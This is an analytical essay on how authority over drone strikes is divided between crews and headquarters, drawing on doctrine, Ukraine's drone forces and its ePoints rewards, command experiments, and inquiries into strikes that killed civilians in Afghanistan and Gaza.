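Some arrangements let the crew act quickly while headquarters keeps the power to overrule it. Under command by negation, a subordinate must keep a superior informed but may act unless the superior forbids it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-32*, the American doctrine for joint operations at sea, describes it as the way a naval commander controls subordinates to whom he has delegated defence against aircraft, submarines or ships. According to CNA, an American research organization, the Navy designed this division of command to react quickly and to survive attack.

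Letting a crew announce a strike and proceed unless brigade objects suits drones that take a while to reach their targets. Suppose a pilot reports that he is going for the truck by the culvert and launches at once. If the flight takes eight minutes, brigade has almost eight minutes to object, and the crew loses no time. An FPV drone hovering thirty seconds from its target leaves brigade little time to object.

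The original numbers allow a rough estimate of the gain. If headquarters stops half of the crew's wrong strikes in time and never stops a correct one, the expected loss from mistakes falls from 5 to 2.5, and the value of the crew's strike rises from 4.5 to 7.0. Waiting for approval is then better only if the target has less than about a 10 per cent chance of escaping, compared with 42 per cent before. A real headquarters would also stop some correct strikes, which would reduce the gain.

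In *Mission Command and the United States Navy* (2017), Schaub, an Army major writing at the Naval War College, rejects the Navy's claim that command by negation is a form of mission command. He argues that command by negation depends on constant communication, because a superior can overrule only what he knows about. He places it closer to detailed command and thinks it weakens trust and initiative. He goes too far in saying it requires approval for every action by default, since the doctrine expects subordinates to act without delay. But an officer whose superior overrules him every week will probably start asking first, and the veto then becomes an approval requirement in practice.

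The Joint Chiefs of Staff consider command by negation, in which a crew may act unless a commander objects, especially important when an enemy contests the radio spectrum. But jamming also prevents the commander from vetoing a strike. That is acceptable when the target is vehicles in the field, but dangerous when it is a named person in a city, where the crew's own judgement is not good enough. The crew must have explicit approval before striking such a person.

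### Who decides which method applies

The main objection to deciding by situation is that someone must first assess the situation. If brigade does this while a truck is in view, the crew has to wait to learn who may decide. If the crew does it, it must estimate how likely it is to be wrong. A pilot who has mistaken an ambulance for an ammunition truck is likely to be overconfident in that judgment, so he will not ask for help when he most needs it.

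A general who can see the video may sincerely believe that he understands the scene better than the pilot. Without a default, his subordinates have no rule to cite if he takes over. Supporters of mission command therefore worry that an army that promises to judge each case on its merits will end up deciding most cases at the top.

The practical answer is to settle as much as possible in advance, so that the pilot and the duty officer don't have to judge in the moment who understands the scene better. Alberts and colleagues want the commander to set out the method of command in his planning guidance and to include a reminder that it may have to change. For a drone company, the guidance could list signs that both the pilot and the duty officer can recognize. It could let the pilot choose the target himself in open country, but require him to ask before striking within 200 metres of a house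 and to get approval before attacking a named person.

Rules like these meet much of the objection, but they weaken the claim that deciding by situation has no default. The army now has several defaults, one for each kind of case, and headquarters wrote them all. It still needs another for cases that fit none of the rules, such as a boat carrying both soldiers and villagers. Supporters of mission command would tell the pilot to follow the commander's intent, and supporters of directed control would tell him to ask for instructions. Deciding by situation gives the pilot no answer until someone chooses between these two.

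### Switching under fire

Changing method in the middle of a battle also requires people who can work in both ways. According to Schaub, American commanders at Guadalcanal were still exercising detailed control more than a year after Admiral King's 1941 message against it. He thinks it took another three years of war to produce leaders who commanded as King wanted. This history suggests that an order alone does not change habits, though Schaub covers it in only a few sentences and does not rule out other causes, such as inexperience.

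Old habits also slowed the Navy's later change. In *CWC Revisited*, Doerr (1986) considered the doctrine of delegating to separate warfare commanders sound, but noted how hard it was to tell a destroyer squadron commander that his place in battle was aboard a carrier. The handbook by Alberts and colleagues names institutional inertia as a major barrier to agility. It adds that American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan adapted how they commanded, but mostly by improvising, and that nobody had rigorously tested those adaptations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Future of Command and Control* (2017), a concept note since withdrawn, concluded that adaptable command would require a change in military culture.

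Shifting control up to headquarters is probably easier than shifting it down to crews. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) describes an army drawn towards tighter control because it likes technology and efficiency and because senior commanders now have better information. Crews used to choosing their own targets can start following a list immediately, even if they dislike it, but crews that have always worked from a list have had no practice in choosing. Schaub, drawing on earlier research, cites the Israeli army of the 1950s to the 1970s as one that relied on brief mission orders but could still exercise detailed control when necessary. The difficulty of shifting control down is a reason to train crews mainly in mission command, even if headquarters will often direct them.

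Staffs also need practice, because an officer who has never approved a strike will be slow to handle the first request. Conley wants exercises in which commanders and staffs try different ways of commanding and see the results. She acknowledged in 2013 that no roadmap existed for the change. In a later talk, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, she said the American military was only starting to ask how to recognize agility.

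An order to switch has to reach every crew, a difficulty that training cannot remove. If brigade announces at 02:00 that crews must ask before striking, a crew that misses the message will go on attacking without asking. If brigade waits until jamming begins to give crews more freedom, many will never hear about it. The change to local decisions therefore has to happen automatically when the link fails, on terms the crews already know. A change to tighter control can wait for a message, but brigade must have each crew confirm it and assume that any crew that hasn't replied is still working under the old rules.

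## Which arrangement fights better: evidence from Ukraine and from command experiments

No army appears to have published a trial comparing similar drone units under mission command and under directed control. The war in Ukraine is the nearest substitute. OSW (2025), a commentary from a Polish research centre, credits drones with nearly 85 per cent of the enemy targets destroyed on the front line and with 70 to 80 per cent of Russian casualties. It attributes part of their effect to a drastically shorter chain of command, because units in the combat zone fly their own drones. But a shorter chain doesn't necessarily give pilots more choice, since a brigade that no longer has to ask a higher headquarters for artillery may still choose every target for them.

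### From volunteer teams to a drone command

In 2022 many Ukrainian drone teams were volunteers or ordinary soldiers with commercial quadcopters, and they mostly watched the enemy. In Kyiv Post's *Lethal Drones Can Do Everything*, a lieutenant colonel with the call sign "Horse" says crews then started dropping munitions from small quadcopters, and the army organized units to attack with drones when guns and shells ran short.

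His own battalion covered the whole front of the 54th Mechanized Brigade from a closed command post 20 kilometres back. Staff there watched the front, identified targets, decided the order in which to hit them, scheduled the crews, and matched the ammunition to the target. The crew chose the method and controlled the last moments of the flight. Judged by the five choices, the battalion mostly exercised directed control.

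The arrangement was workable partly because Horse's drones needed 10 to 20 minutes to reach a target, so a minute of discussion beforehand added little delay. His priorities also changed with the fighting, from enemy infantry during an assault to trucks unloading supplies in a lull, and staff at a command post could see that change sooner than a pilot could.

Other units seem to work in the same way. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Control Duty Officer*, a job advertisement for a drone battalion, lists coordinating crews and marking targets among the officer's duties. Méheut and Konovalova (2026), in *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report, describe an underground command post where software uses different colours to mark Russian equipment, Ukrainian forces and cases where the two are hard to tell apart in what the drones see. When a Russian soldier ran along a tree line, a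 duty officer logged his coordinates. Three units are too few to show how common this arrangement is, but they fit poorly with the idea that Ukrainian pilots roam the front and hit whatever they like.

Some pilots have also moved further from the front. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) reports that the Nemesis regiment's ground crews launch drones for pilots who may be thousands of kilometres away. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (2026), the 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment flies heavy one-way drones by satellite internet from control rooms that can be anywhere in Ukraine. The drones strike targets about 35 to 300 kilometres behind the front, a range known as "middle strike". The regiment's pilots don't have a local view of the fighting that headquarters lacks.

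The command structure above these units became more centralized too. Ukraine made the Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch in 2024. In June 2025 it combined them with the Drone Line's units in one grouping. The Drone Line is a presidential project to expand the most effective drone formations. Ukrainian News' *AFU create grouping of Unmanned Systems Forces* quotes the branch's promise of "a single vertical of control" under its commander, Robert Brovdi. The unification is incomplete because the 422nd belongs to the Ground Forces and fights under an army corps.

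A single command makes it easier to move a good drone regiment to a threatened sector, but a corps commander with his own regiment doesn't have to ask for one. Neither arrangement determines whether the duty officer or the pilot chooses the target.

### Points for results

Since late 2024 Ukraine has combined orders with a market. The scheme is officially called Army of Drones Bonus and informally ePoints. Kabachynskyi, in *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, traces it to the Ministry of Digital Transformation. It works like this:

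1. The government sets a number of points for each kind of result.
2. A unit, within its orders, decides what to attack and how, and uploads video of the result.
3. Officials check the video and award the points to the unit.
4. The unit spends them on Brave1 Market, a state website that sells drones, ground robots and jamming equipment.
5. A state agency signs the contract with the manufacturer, which delivers directly to the unit.

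The centre sets rewards for results without prescribing how to get them. This is control by incentive, and it fits neither of the two classic types. Nobody orders a crew to hunt air-defence vehicles, but the crew knows that finding one will let its unit buy more drones.

In 2025 killing a Russian soldier earned a unit 6 points and destroying a tank earned 40. That autumn the ministry doubled the points for a soldier to 12. Бондаренко (2026), in *В пять раз больше мотивации*, reported the newest change on 4 December. Among long-range drones, intercepting a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 now earns five times as many points as intercepting an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed. If interceptors cost the same for both, a unit earns more points on average by targeting the jets as long as its chance of hitting one is more than a fifth of its chance of hitting a Shahed. For example, a unit that hits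 half the Shaheds it targets would earn more by targeting jets even if it hit only one in eight.

Points buy equipment. Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million of them by November 2026, worth $195 million according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That makes each point worth about $115. If the 2025 values still applied, an enemy soldier would be worth roughly $1,400 in equipment and a tank $4,600.

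This does give units the power to choose their own drones and weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency* reports more than 400 participating units and 800 products, from which each unit picks what it needs for its part of the front. A battalion whose FPV drones keep losing their signal can order fibre-optic ones without having to convince a procurement office of the problem.

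The transfer is limited in size, though, because most drones still reach the front by other routes. Ukrinform's *Військові цьогоріч замовили понад 590 тисяч дронів на Brave1 Market* (2026) reports more than 590,000 drones ordered through the website in nine months. At that rate, orders would total about 790,000 a year, less than a sixth of the 5 million or more drones that Ukraine makes or buys annually.

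### When points and the plan diverge

A unit that depends on points has a reason to pursue them at the expense of the plan. Suppose, with invented values, that a brigade needs a supply truck stopped before dawn. Hitting the truck earns 8 points and the pilot has an even chance of doing so, so the attempt earns 4 points on average. Hitting an air-defence vehicle ten kilometres away earns 40 points and he has a one-in-five chance, so that attempt earns 8 on average. The pilot can expect more points from attacking the vehicle, although the brigade's attack may depend on stopping the truck.

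The drone operator's commander may not correct him, because the points go to the unit and the commander wants the drones too. The correction would have to come from whoever needs the truck stopped, perhaps the neighbouring infantry battalion or the brigade. Ordinary orders can do this, and the scheme doesn't release a unit from them. The risk is greatest when orders are vague, which is also when a unit has the most freedom to choose its means.

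A crew that watches an empty road all night, or lets a truck pass because brigade wants to see where it goes, does useful work but has no strike video to upload. The government has responded by also awarding points for reconnaissance, minelaying, supply runs and evacuation, and in March 2026 the ministry added a multiplier for new methods, according to UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated*. The multiplier at least gives units a reason to try tactics that no points list could have anticipated, such as using heavy bomber drones to set down ground robots behind Russian lines, which Udinmwen (2026) describes in *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots*.

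The assigned values also change slowly. The government had to amend a Cabinet resolution to raise the value of jet drones. That process is fast for a state but too slow for a brigade commander, whose needs can change overnight.

Sinead Baker's Business Insider report, reposted by Low (2026), says that point values steer units and that the high command raises or lowers them to signal new priorities. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov made a similar claim about the higher reward for enemy soldiers, saying "It paid off" in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

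The published totals only partly support his claim. hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026) reports that drones hit about 820,000 targets in 2025, including 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. This averages about 68,000 targets and 20,000 soldiers a month. According to Fedorov's figures, units hit 151,200 targets and killed or seriously wounded 35,300 soldiers in March 2026.

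| | Monthly average, 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All targets hit | about 68,000 | 151,200 | +121% |
| Soldiers killed or seriously wounded | 20,000 | 35,300 | +77% |
| Soldiers as a share of all targets | 29% | 23% | |

Soldiers made up a smaller share after the reward increased than before, assuming both totals count them the same way. The comparison is rough because the 2025 average hides growth during the year and the scheme has since added new kinds of work. But if the higher reward had made units turn sharply towards infantry, the share should have risen.

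An earlier official claim has similar weaknesses. UNITED24 Media (2025) reported that confirmed kills had doubled within about ten months of the scheme's launch. Over the same months more units joined, and crews that had never sent in their videos now had a reason to. The scheme would have raised the number of *confirmed* kills even if nobody had fought any better.

More kills do not necessarily hold ground. The Kyiv Independent cites an estimate by the mapping project DeepState that Russian forces occupied another 4,336 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, because new contract soldiers replaced those lost. It also notes that Ukraine was short of infantry. A points table rewards drone crews for their own results, but the outcome of a battle may depend on whether any infantry remain to hold the trenches.

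### What Mission Control and Hryfon Zakhid centralize

Two newer systems do different things, although both look like a return to central direction. They can be compared by whether each centralizes knowledge, the allocation of crews and equipment, or the choice of means.

Mission Control, a system in which crews record each flight, mainly centralizes information. Its software turns their entries into reports that crews used to write on paper. Deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko told Military Times that the ministry had known about successful strikes but "didn't have information about failures". With data on both, it can calculate the share of flights that succeed and the cost of each success. A drone that scores 100 hits in 150 flights is a better purchase than one that scores 100 in 400, but the ministry could not distinguish them using the old records.

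Brigade commanders see data from their own brigade, and corps commanders see data from their corps. The officials' descriptions don't mention generals approving strikes through Mission Control. But in UNN's *Mission Control for drone management in DELTA is being launched*, Fedorov promised commanders a complete picture of missions in real time, monthly ratings, and decisions made without "intuition". A commander who can see every route as a crew flies it will sometimes want to change one. And if failures count against a crew's rating, pilots may start avoiding difficult targets, which the points are meant to encourage them to attack.

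*Ukraine’s new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes Hryfon Zakhid, a tablet app that lets one operator send crews their targets instantly, without using the radio. According to TSN's *Координати передають митєво! Таємно українська система «Грифон-Захід»*, soldiers send a target's coordinates and photographs to the command post, and the software picks the crew that can deal with the target fastest and most effectively. The two accounts are compatible if the software proposes a crew and the operator sends the order, but neither covers how often the operator overrules the software.

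This is central allocation, and it also decides much of the means. The operator chooses the target, and the choice of crew largely determines which drone is used and how soon it can strike. The pilot still decides how to carry out the strike and presumably has the power to break it off.

Choosing the drone crew centrally may save time, although people who argue about drones usually assume that central decisions are slow. Suppose a reconnaissance team finds a truck, and three FPV crews could reach it in four, seven and eleven minutes. If the team calls the only crew it knows, it may get the one that needs eleven minutes. An operator who can see all three sends the nearest. Supporters of delegation worry about the delay from passing a request up through several levels, but here it goes through only one operator with a tablet.

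| System | Knowledge | Allocation | Choice of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| ePoints | The ministry receives video of results | Units order part of their own equipment; top scorers get the best of it first | Units choose; prices influence which targets they prefer |
| Mission Control | Commanders receive data on each flight, including failures | No direct role, though the data can guide supply | No direct role |
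| Hryfon Zakhid | The command post receives coordinates and photographs | One operator assigns crews with the help of software | The operator picks the target and indirectly the drone; the crew picks the method |

Ukrainian units now have more say over what they buy, but headquarters knows far more about what they do with it, and an operator at a command post may assign their next target. Méheut and Konovalova report that by August 2026 Delta, the battlefield system that contains Mission Control, had won credit for helping to slow Russian advances almost to a standstill. Even if Delta deserves the credit, it gives the same information to the duty officer and to other units, so its success does not favour either arrangement over the other.

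### Russia and Rubikon

Russia's experience suggests that delegation is not decisive. Western analysts usually describe Russian command as centralized, and for a time Russia's drone forces did lag. In 2024 the Russian defence ministry created Rubikon, a centre that tests drones, trains crews and sends its own well-supplied detachments to the sectors that matter most to Moscow. These detachments became known for attacking Ukrainian supply vehicles and drone crews instead of infantry in trenches.

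The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found that Russian tactical drones were achieving some effects of "battlefield air interdiction", which once required aircraft. This kind of interdiction means striking roads, depots and command posts just behind the front so that troops at the front run short of supplies and reinforcements. The institute assessed that these strikes enabled Russian advances in eastern Ukraine. It later tied Russian gains around Pokrovsk, a Ukrainian supply hub until about July 2025, to the same kind of interdiction.

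Interdiction suits central planning. Destroying one truck achieves little, but closing a road for three weeks can leave a brigade short of supplies. To keep the road closed, someone has to hold crews to the same stretch even when better targets turn up elsewhere. Ukraine has drawn a similar conclusion. Its defence ministry announced plans to weight points by range because it wanted to cut Russian supply lines and kill drone crews in 2026, hi-tech.ua reported.

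Rubikon's record does not prove that its headquarters chooses targets well. Moscow clearly allocates the detachments, but public accounts contain little about who approves a particular strike. Rubikon's crews also had better equipment and training than most, and any unit with those advantages should have done well.

Elsewhere in the Russian army, commanders have wasted skilled crews. In September 2024 two experienced drone operators known as Ernest and Goodwin recorded a video saying that their commander had broken up their team and was sending them into an infantry assault. Both died in the assault. Russian military bloggers reacted with outrage, and the defence minister ordered an inquiry.

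The officer blamed for sending trained drone pilots to storm trenches was a regimental commander using his own discretion, though critics of Russia often treat such stories as evidence against rigid central command. A rule from Moscow forbidding this would have restricted him and might have saved the pilots. Delegating to field officers helps drone crews only if those officers understand what the crews are for.

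### What military history adds

Until recently, most scholars of military effectiveness thought that decentralized armies fight better, according to Miller's *Mission Command in a Multi-Domain Littoral Environment*, an article for the Australian Army. The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes the fullest argument for this view. In the early nineteenth century, a general could see most of a battlefield because soldiers fought in dense blocks. Rifles, breech-loading guns and automatic fire made such blocks suicidal, so soldiers spread out. By 1918 even a junior officer could not see or shout to most of his men, so they had to decide for themselves what to do.

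Biddle's theory supports delegation only when commanders can neither see the battlefield nor communicate. Drone video lets them see much of it, while jamming cuts their communications, so the theory has different implications for a Reaper over an undefended desert than for an FPV team under heavy jamming.

The historical cases for mission command are the German army in both world wars, Israel's in 1967 and the United States Marines in 1991. Admirers of the German army reasonably explain its two defeats by naval and air power, industry and alliances, but causes other than the command system may also explain the victories in these cases. Israel destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground in the first hours of the 1967 war, and the Marines attacked an army that had been under bombardment for more than five weeks. Stahel also questions how much independence junior German officers had,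 which weakens the most influential case.

Other studies compare types of state. Caitlin Talmadge argues that dictators who fear a coup centralize command, and that their armies fight worse as a result. Jason Lyall finds something similar in states that repress part of their population. Both are plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the poor performance comes from central command alone. A ruler who fears his officers may also promote them for loyalty and keep their units from training together, and repressed soldiers have less reason to fight.

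Miller is more persuaded by research on when each method works. Ryan Grauer thinks centralized command suits armies whose tactical surroundings change slowly. Theo Farrell argues that an army should delegate while it is exploring possible solutions and centralize to exploit one worth copying. In his study of the First World War, Michael Hunzeker argues that adaptive armies let units experiment and then used central authority to spread what worked. He also notes that armies moved control of artillery fire up and down the chain of command within a single day.

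Ukraine's drone forces fit Hunzeker's description well. Units experiment with what they buy, and Mission Control is supposed to identify which experiments are worth copying. Like Honcharuk's argument about fast adaptation, this is a reason to let units choose their equipment and methods, but hardly their targets.

Field research on Ukraine points towards tighter control of major attacks. Miller summarizes a 2025 paper by Jack Watling of RUSI, a London defence institute, which sets out the order a successful assault now has to follow. Drones survey a sector, then drones and artillery cut it off. Ground robots, guns and other weapons wear down the defenders and pin them in place before tanks and infantry in armoured carriers close in. A commander will lose his vehicles if he sends them in before the earlier stages are complete.

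So someone above a drone company has to tell it which stage the battle has reached. A truck on the supply road matters more than a machine gun in the trench during the second stage, but less during the last. Once the company knows the stage, it can probably choose individual targets itself.

### Experiments with teams

Battles differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of command, so they have also studied it in laboratory experiments with groups. The best known of these use ELICIT, a computer game that the American Defense Department's command and control research programme sponsored in the 2000s. Seventeen players try to work out the who, what, where and when of a planned terrorist attack. Each player receives four of the game's 68 short facts, and no player can solve the problem with those four alone.

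In the hierarchical version, a coordinator sits above four team leaders, each with three members, and each team handles one of the four questions. Members can see only their own team's shared page, while the coordinator can see all four pages. The flat version has no leaders, and everyone can see every page. Researchers then compare how far the facts spread, how many players find the answer and how long they take.

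In ELICIT, flat groups spread the facts more widely, as the rules almost guarantee, and in the early trials they also tended to do better at solving the problem. The design limits how far these results apply to drones. Each seventeen-person session produces one result, for either a hierarchical or a flat group, so ten sessions involve 170 people but only ten groups to compare. Hierarchical players also have both less authority and less information, so the game cannot separate the effects of the two. A brigade can show its pilots everything and still require approval for each target, but the ELICIT results do not show whether that would work better than letting them choose.

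The game is also a puzzle that rewards pooling facts. Players don't have to act before a target reaches cover, and no one gets hurt if they answer incorrectly.

Chanuwas Aswamenakul, Paul Smaldino and Tyler Marghetis, whose work Miller summarizes, use a formal model to argue that organizations should centralize if they need quick decisions and decentralize if they need good ones. Supporters of mission command say nearly the reverse, that headquarters is careful and slow while the crew is fast.

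"Decentralized" means different things in the two views. In the model, a decentralized group takes time to explore many options before it settles on one, and a single decider saves that time. In a drone unit, the pilot is already a single decider, and "centralized" often means that he must wait for two or three other people. Both views are consistent with decisions being faster when fewer people have to agree. The faster arrangement could be the pilot alone or one operator with a tablet, but not a chain in which a pilot, a company commander, a battalion staff and a brigade lawyer must each agree in turn.

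The economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos describe a different trade-off, between adapting to local surprises and coordinating with others. Many Ukrainian units seem to divide decisions along these lines in practice. The pilot handles local problems such as flying around a new jammer, while the command post handles coordination, such as keeping four crews from attacking the same vehicle.

### What a fair comparison would need

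Ukraine publishes a ranking of its drone units, but how the best ones choose their means may be a poor guide for the rest. Hi-tech.ua's list of the ten highest scorers of 2025 includes Brovdi's old unit, the security service's special operations centre, Lasar's Group, Nemesis and the Third Assault Brigade. Only one of the ten, a drone battalion of the 63rd Mechanized Brigade, comes from an ordinary mechanized brigade.

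Famous units attract good pilots and can choose among volunteers. High scorers get first access to the best equipment, which helps them score again. The Drone Line deliberately gave more people and money to units that were already succeeding. If these units also give their pilots more freedom, that may be a result of their quality, since commanders delegate more readily to people they trust. For countries that want to copy the structure, Molloy warns that setting up new drone units does not by itself show that they are ready to fight.

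Differences in training and talent between pilots can be large enough to completely hide a moderate difference between two ways of giving orders. Horse, a commander, said that up to 40 per cent of drones were lost for one reason or another, while one of his pilots, doing the same kind of work, hit with every flight.

Differences in exposure to jamming can reverse a comparison between units. In an invented example, battalion A lets its pilots choose the means and battalion B directs them from a command post. Each flies 100 missions. A flies 80 under light jamming, where 60 per cent hit, and 20 under heavy jamming, where 20 per cent hit, for a total of 52 hits. B flies 20 under light jamming, where 70 per cent hit, and 80 under heavy jamming, where 25 per cent hit, for a total of 34. A ranks well ahead on total hits, although B had the higher hit rate under both light and heavy jamming.

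Mission Control's records could remove some of these difficulties, because they link each flight to a drone type, a route and a result. The items officials have listed do not include who chose the target or how long the crew waited for an answer. If those were added, a brigade could run a small trial using companies with the same drones on the same stretch of front, targeting only vehicles in open country, far from houses. Each week it would draw lots to decide whether pilots chose their own targets or asked the duty officer. It would then count the targets that escaped during the wait, the strikes on decoys and wrecks, and the drones used. It would also need to ask the infantry whether the trucks had stopped coming.

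## Where the choice was made in drone strikes that went wrong

A trial restricted to vehicles in open country would leave out the worst mistakes, those that kill civilians. Most of what is known about these mistakes comes from inquiries and press reports on single attacks, four of which are documented in enough detail to trace who decided what.

| Attack | Who approved it | What that person relied on | Aircraft and weapon | Deaths | Discipline |
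|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, February 2010 | Ground commander | Reports from a Predator crew | Kiowa helicopter; Hellfire missiles and rockets | Up to 23 | Four reprimands, two letters of admonishment |
| Kabul, August 2021 | General at the airport | A strike cell's identification of the target | Drone; Hellfire missile | 10 | None |
| Aid convoy, Gaza, April 2024 | Brigade staff, without the required approval from division | Drone video and an operator's report of a gun | Hermes 450 drone; three missiles | 7 | Two dismissals from post, three reprimands |
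| Boat in the Caribbean, second strike, September 2025 | Admiral | Video of the wreck and intelligence about the boat | Disputed | 2 of the boat's 11 | None announced |

Two kinds of error recur in these cases. In an error of information, the decision-maker believes something false about the target. In an error of authority, someone makes a decision that belongs to another level or breaks a limit a superior has set.

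### Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, helicopters took off with American special forces for an operation in the village of Khod. An AC-130 gunship escorted them, according to *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of Geographical Imaginations' reconstruction of the attack. At 05:31 the gunship's commander warned that he had fuel for about five more minutes overhead, according to *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. A Predator drone, flown by a crew in Nevada, kept watching three vehicles on a main road.

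The vehicles were about seven miles from the troops. The ground commander suspected the vehicles carried fighters and ordered an airstrike, the Southeast Missourian reported. The Predator normally carried two Hellfire missiles but did not fire. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) says a Kiowa helicopter attacked two SUVs and a pickup, and its crew stopped when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women and children were there.

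The ground commander chose the target, and the helicopter crew controlled the final attack and broke it off. *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, 2010) gave the official toll as up to 23 dead and 12 injured. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported that the U.S. count was 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed the Predator crew first. According to his report, quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Probe rips drone crew in deaths*, the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also faulted the command posts for not giving the ground commander the evidence and analysis he needed. CTV News likewise reported that the order rested on both the crew's inaccurate reports and commanders' flawed analysis. The Air Force's chief of staff acknowledged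 mistakes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Stars and Stripes reported that General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, and that two junior officers received letters of admonishment. The investigation also criticised the special operations headquarters for at first refusing to report that civilians had probably died, although the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene. In mid-March McChrystal took most special operations troops under his direct control. It was unclear whether the Uruzgan strike had prompted the change.

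The Uruzgan strike went wrong because of bad information. The officer who ordered it had the authority to do so and was with the troops in the field, where supporters of mission command want the decision to be made. But he knew about the vehicles mainly through people in Nevada. The Kiowa crew, who were close enough to make out the colour of clothes, were right to abort, though they did so only after they had fired. The case supports letting whoever sees the target best decide whether to abort, and it gives no reason to think that an officer near the battle is also near the target.

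Civilian deaths by drone are also hard to count. Human rights groups told the Los Angeles Times that Air Force drones in Afghanistan rarely fired on civilians themselves but often supplied the intelligence for other weapons that killed them. A database of drone strikes would leave out attacks like the one in Uruzgan, where a drone supplied intelligence but did not fire.

### Kabul

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a strike cell in Qatar was trying to prevent another attack on the evacuation. It wrongly identified Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, as a threat and followed his car around the city. General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at the airport, approved the launch of a Hellfire missile, according to the defence publisher Janes.

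The missile killed Ahmadi and nine others, seven of them children. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists a two-year-old among the dead (CIVIC, 2021). In January 2022, the Pentagon released footage from two MQ-9 Reapers.

General Kenneth McKenzie, who led Central Command, said that the military chose to strike while the car was stationary to lower the risk to bystanders. But the car was in the courtyard of a family home. A child was visible just before the strike, and nobody noticed, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

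Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the data and intelligence the strike team had used. He found an "aggregate process breakdown", but no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021). His full report is classified. He left discipline to commanders, saying "That is commander business" (Army Times, 2021). The generals in charge of Central Command and Special Operations Command then recommended no discipline, and the defense secretary approved their recommendations for improving strike operations (Baldor, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*, 2021).

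The Kabul strike counts against both the claim that senior commanders should decide and the claim that people close to the target should. The general who approved it was in the same city as the target, but neither his rank nor his location helped, because he depended on an identification that was wrong from the start. The Intercept (2021) took the case as evidence that the intelligence behind fatal strikes is often "razor thin".

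Many people took part in the Kabul decision, but the number of reviewers alone doesn't show how reliable a decision is, because they may all miss the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst picks the wrong car in 10 per cent of cases, and that each of three reviewers catches half of the mistakes that reach him. If they judge independently, the error rate falls to 1.25 per cent (10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If they all start from the same briefing and watch the same video, the second and third may catch only mistakes the first has already caught, which would leave the rate at 5 per cent.

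People outside the military found the mistake. The Pentagon first claimed the car was full of explosives. On 10 September the New York Times published a visual investigation concluding that the dead were civilians, as Human Rights Watch (2021) recounts.

### The World Central Kitchen convoy

The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024) gives the fullest public account of a mistaken drone strike, the Israeli attack of 1 April 2024 on workers for World Central Kitchen (WCK), an American food charity. Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, examined the strike for the government. He watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video without sound and spoke to Israeli officers, but had no power to compel evidence.

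The charity had agreed the movement in detail with the Israeli office that coordinates aid. The plan was in an annex to the operations order, which went out separately and a few hours after the order itself. The brigade that watched the convoy, and the drone operator, never received the details. The sequence that evening was roughly this:

1. A locally hired guard on one of the aid trucks fired into the air. The brigade's fire support commander, a major, thought that Hamas was hijacking the convoy.
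2. The trucks entered a warehouse, and WCK's own vehicles parked outside. Two to four gunmen moved among 15 to 20 people there. The major and the brigade's chief of staff classified the gunmen as Hamas.
3. They asked higher command for permission to strike the vehicles. Higher command refused because the vehicles were too near the aid convoy.
4. The division commander directed that there should be no more strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. The brigade commander passed this on to his chief of staff.
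5. As people got into the vehicles to leave, a drone operator thought he saw one of them put a gun in a WCK vehicle.
6. The guards' vehicle, with the gunmen seen earlier, drove north. The WCK vehicles went west and then turned south along the coast.
7. The brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and that the WCK vehicles were now legitimate targets. Between 23:09 and 23:13 the drone struck all three.

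The area was a "humanitarian fire control zone", where any attack needed the division commander's approval. The brigade staff chose the target and time of these strikes without obtaining that approval, and the operators carried them out.

Survivors of the first strike ran to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second ran to the third. Binskin thinks one person probably died in the first vehicle, two in the second and four in the third. Israeli procedure required the brigade to identify the occupants again before each further strike, but the brigade did not do so. Binskin therefore attributes one death to the misidentification and the disregard of the senior commander's intent, and the other six to the breach of procedures and rules of engagement.

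#### Conflicting accounts of the convoy strike

Colonel Nochi Mendel, the dismissed chief of staff, says that he gave the order and does not regret it. Truthout's *Israeli Commander Says He's "Not Sorry" For Ordering WCK Strike* summarises an account in which he was watching the drone's video from a control centre at the Sde Teiman base in Israel. Abushamala (2026), in *Israeli commander shows no remorse for Gaza strikes*, reports that the drone's operators, at Palmachim air base, confirmed to Mendel that an armed man was in the vehicle. The army later said that the supposed gun was a bag. Recordings of conversations between the operators and commanders might settle how firmly anyone confirmed that the man was armed, but the Israeli military has refused to give them to the family of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian who died.

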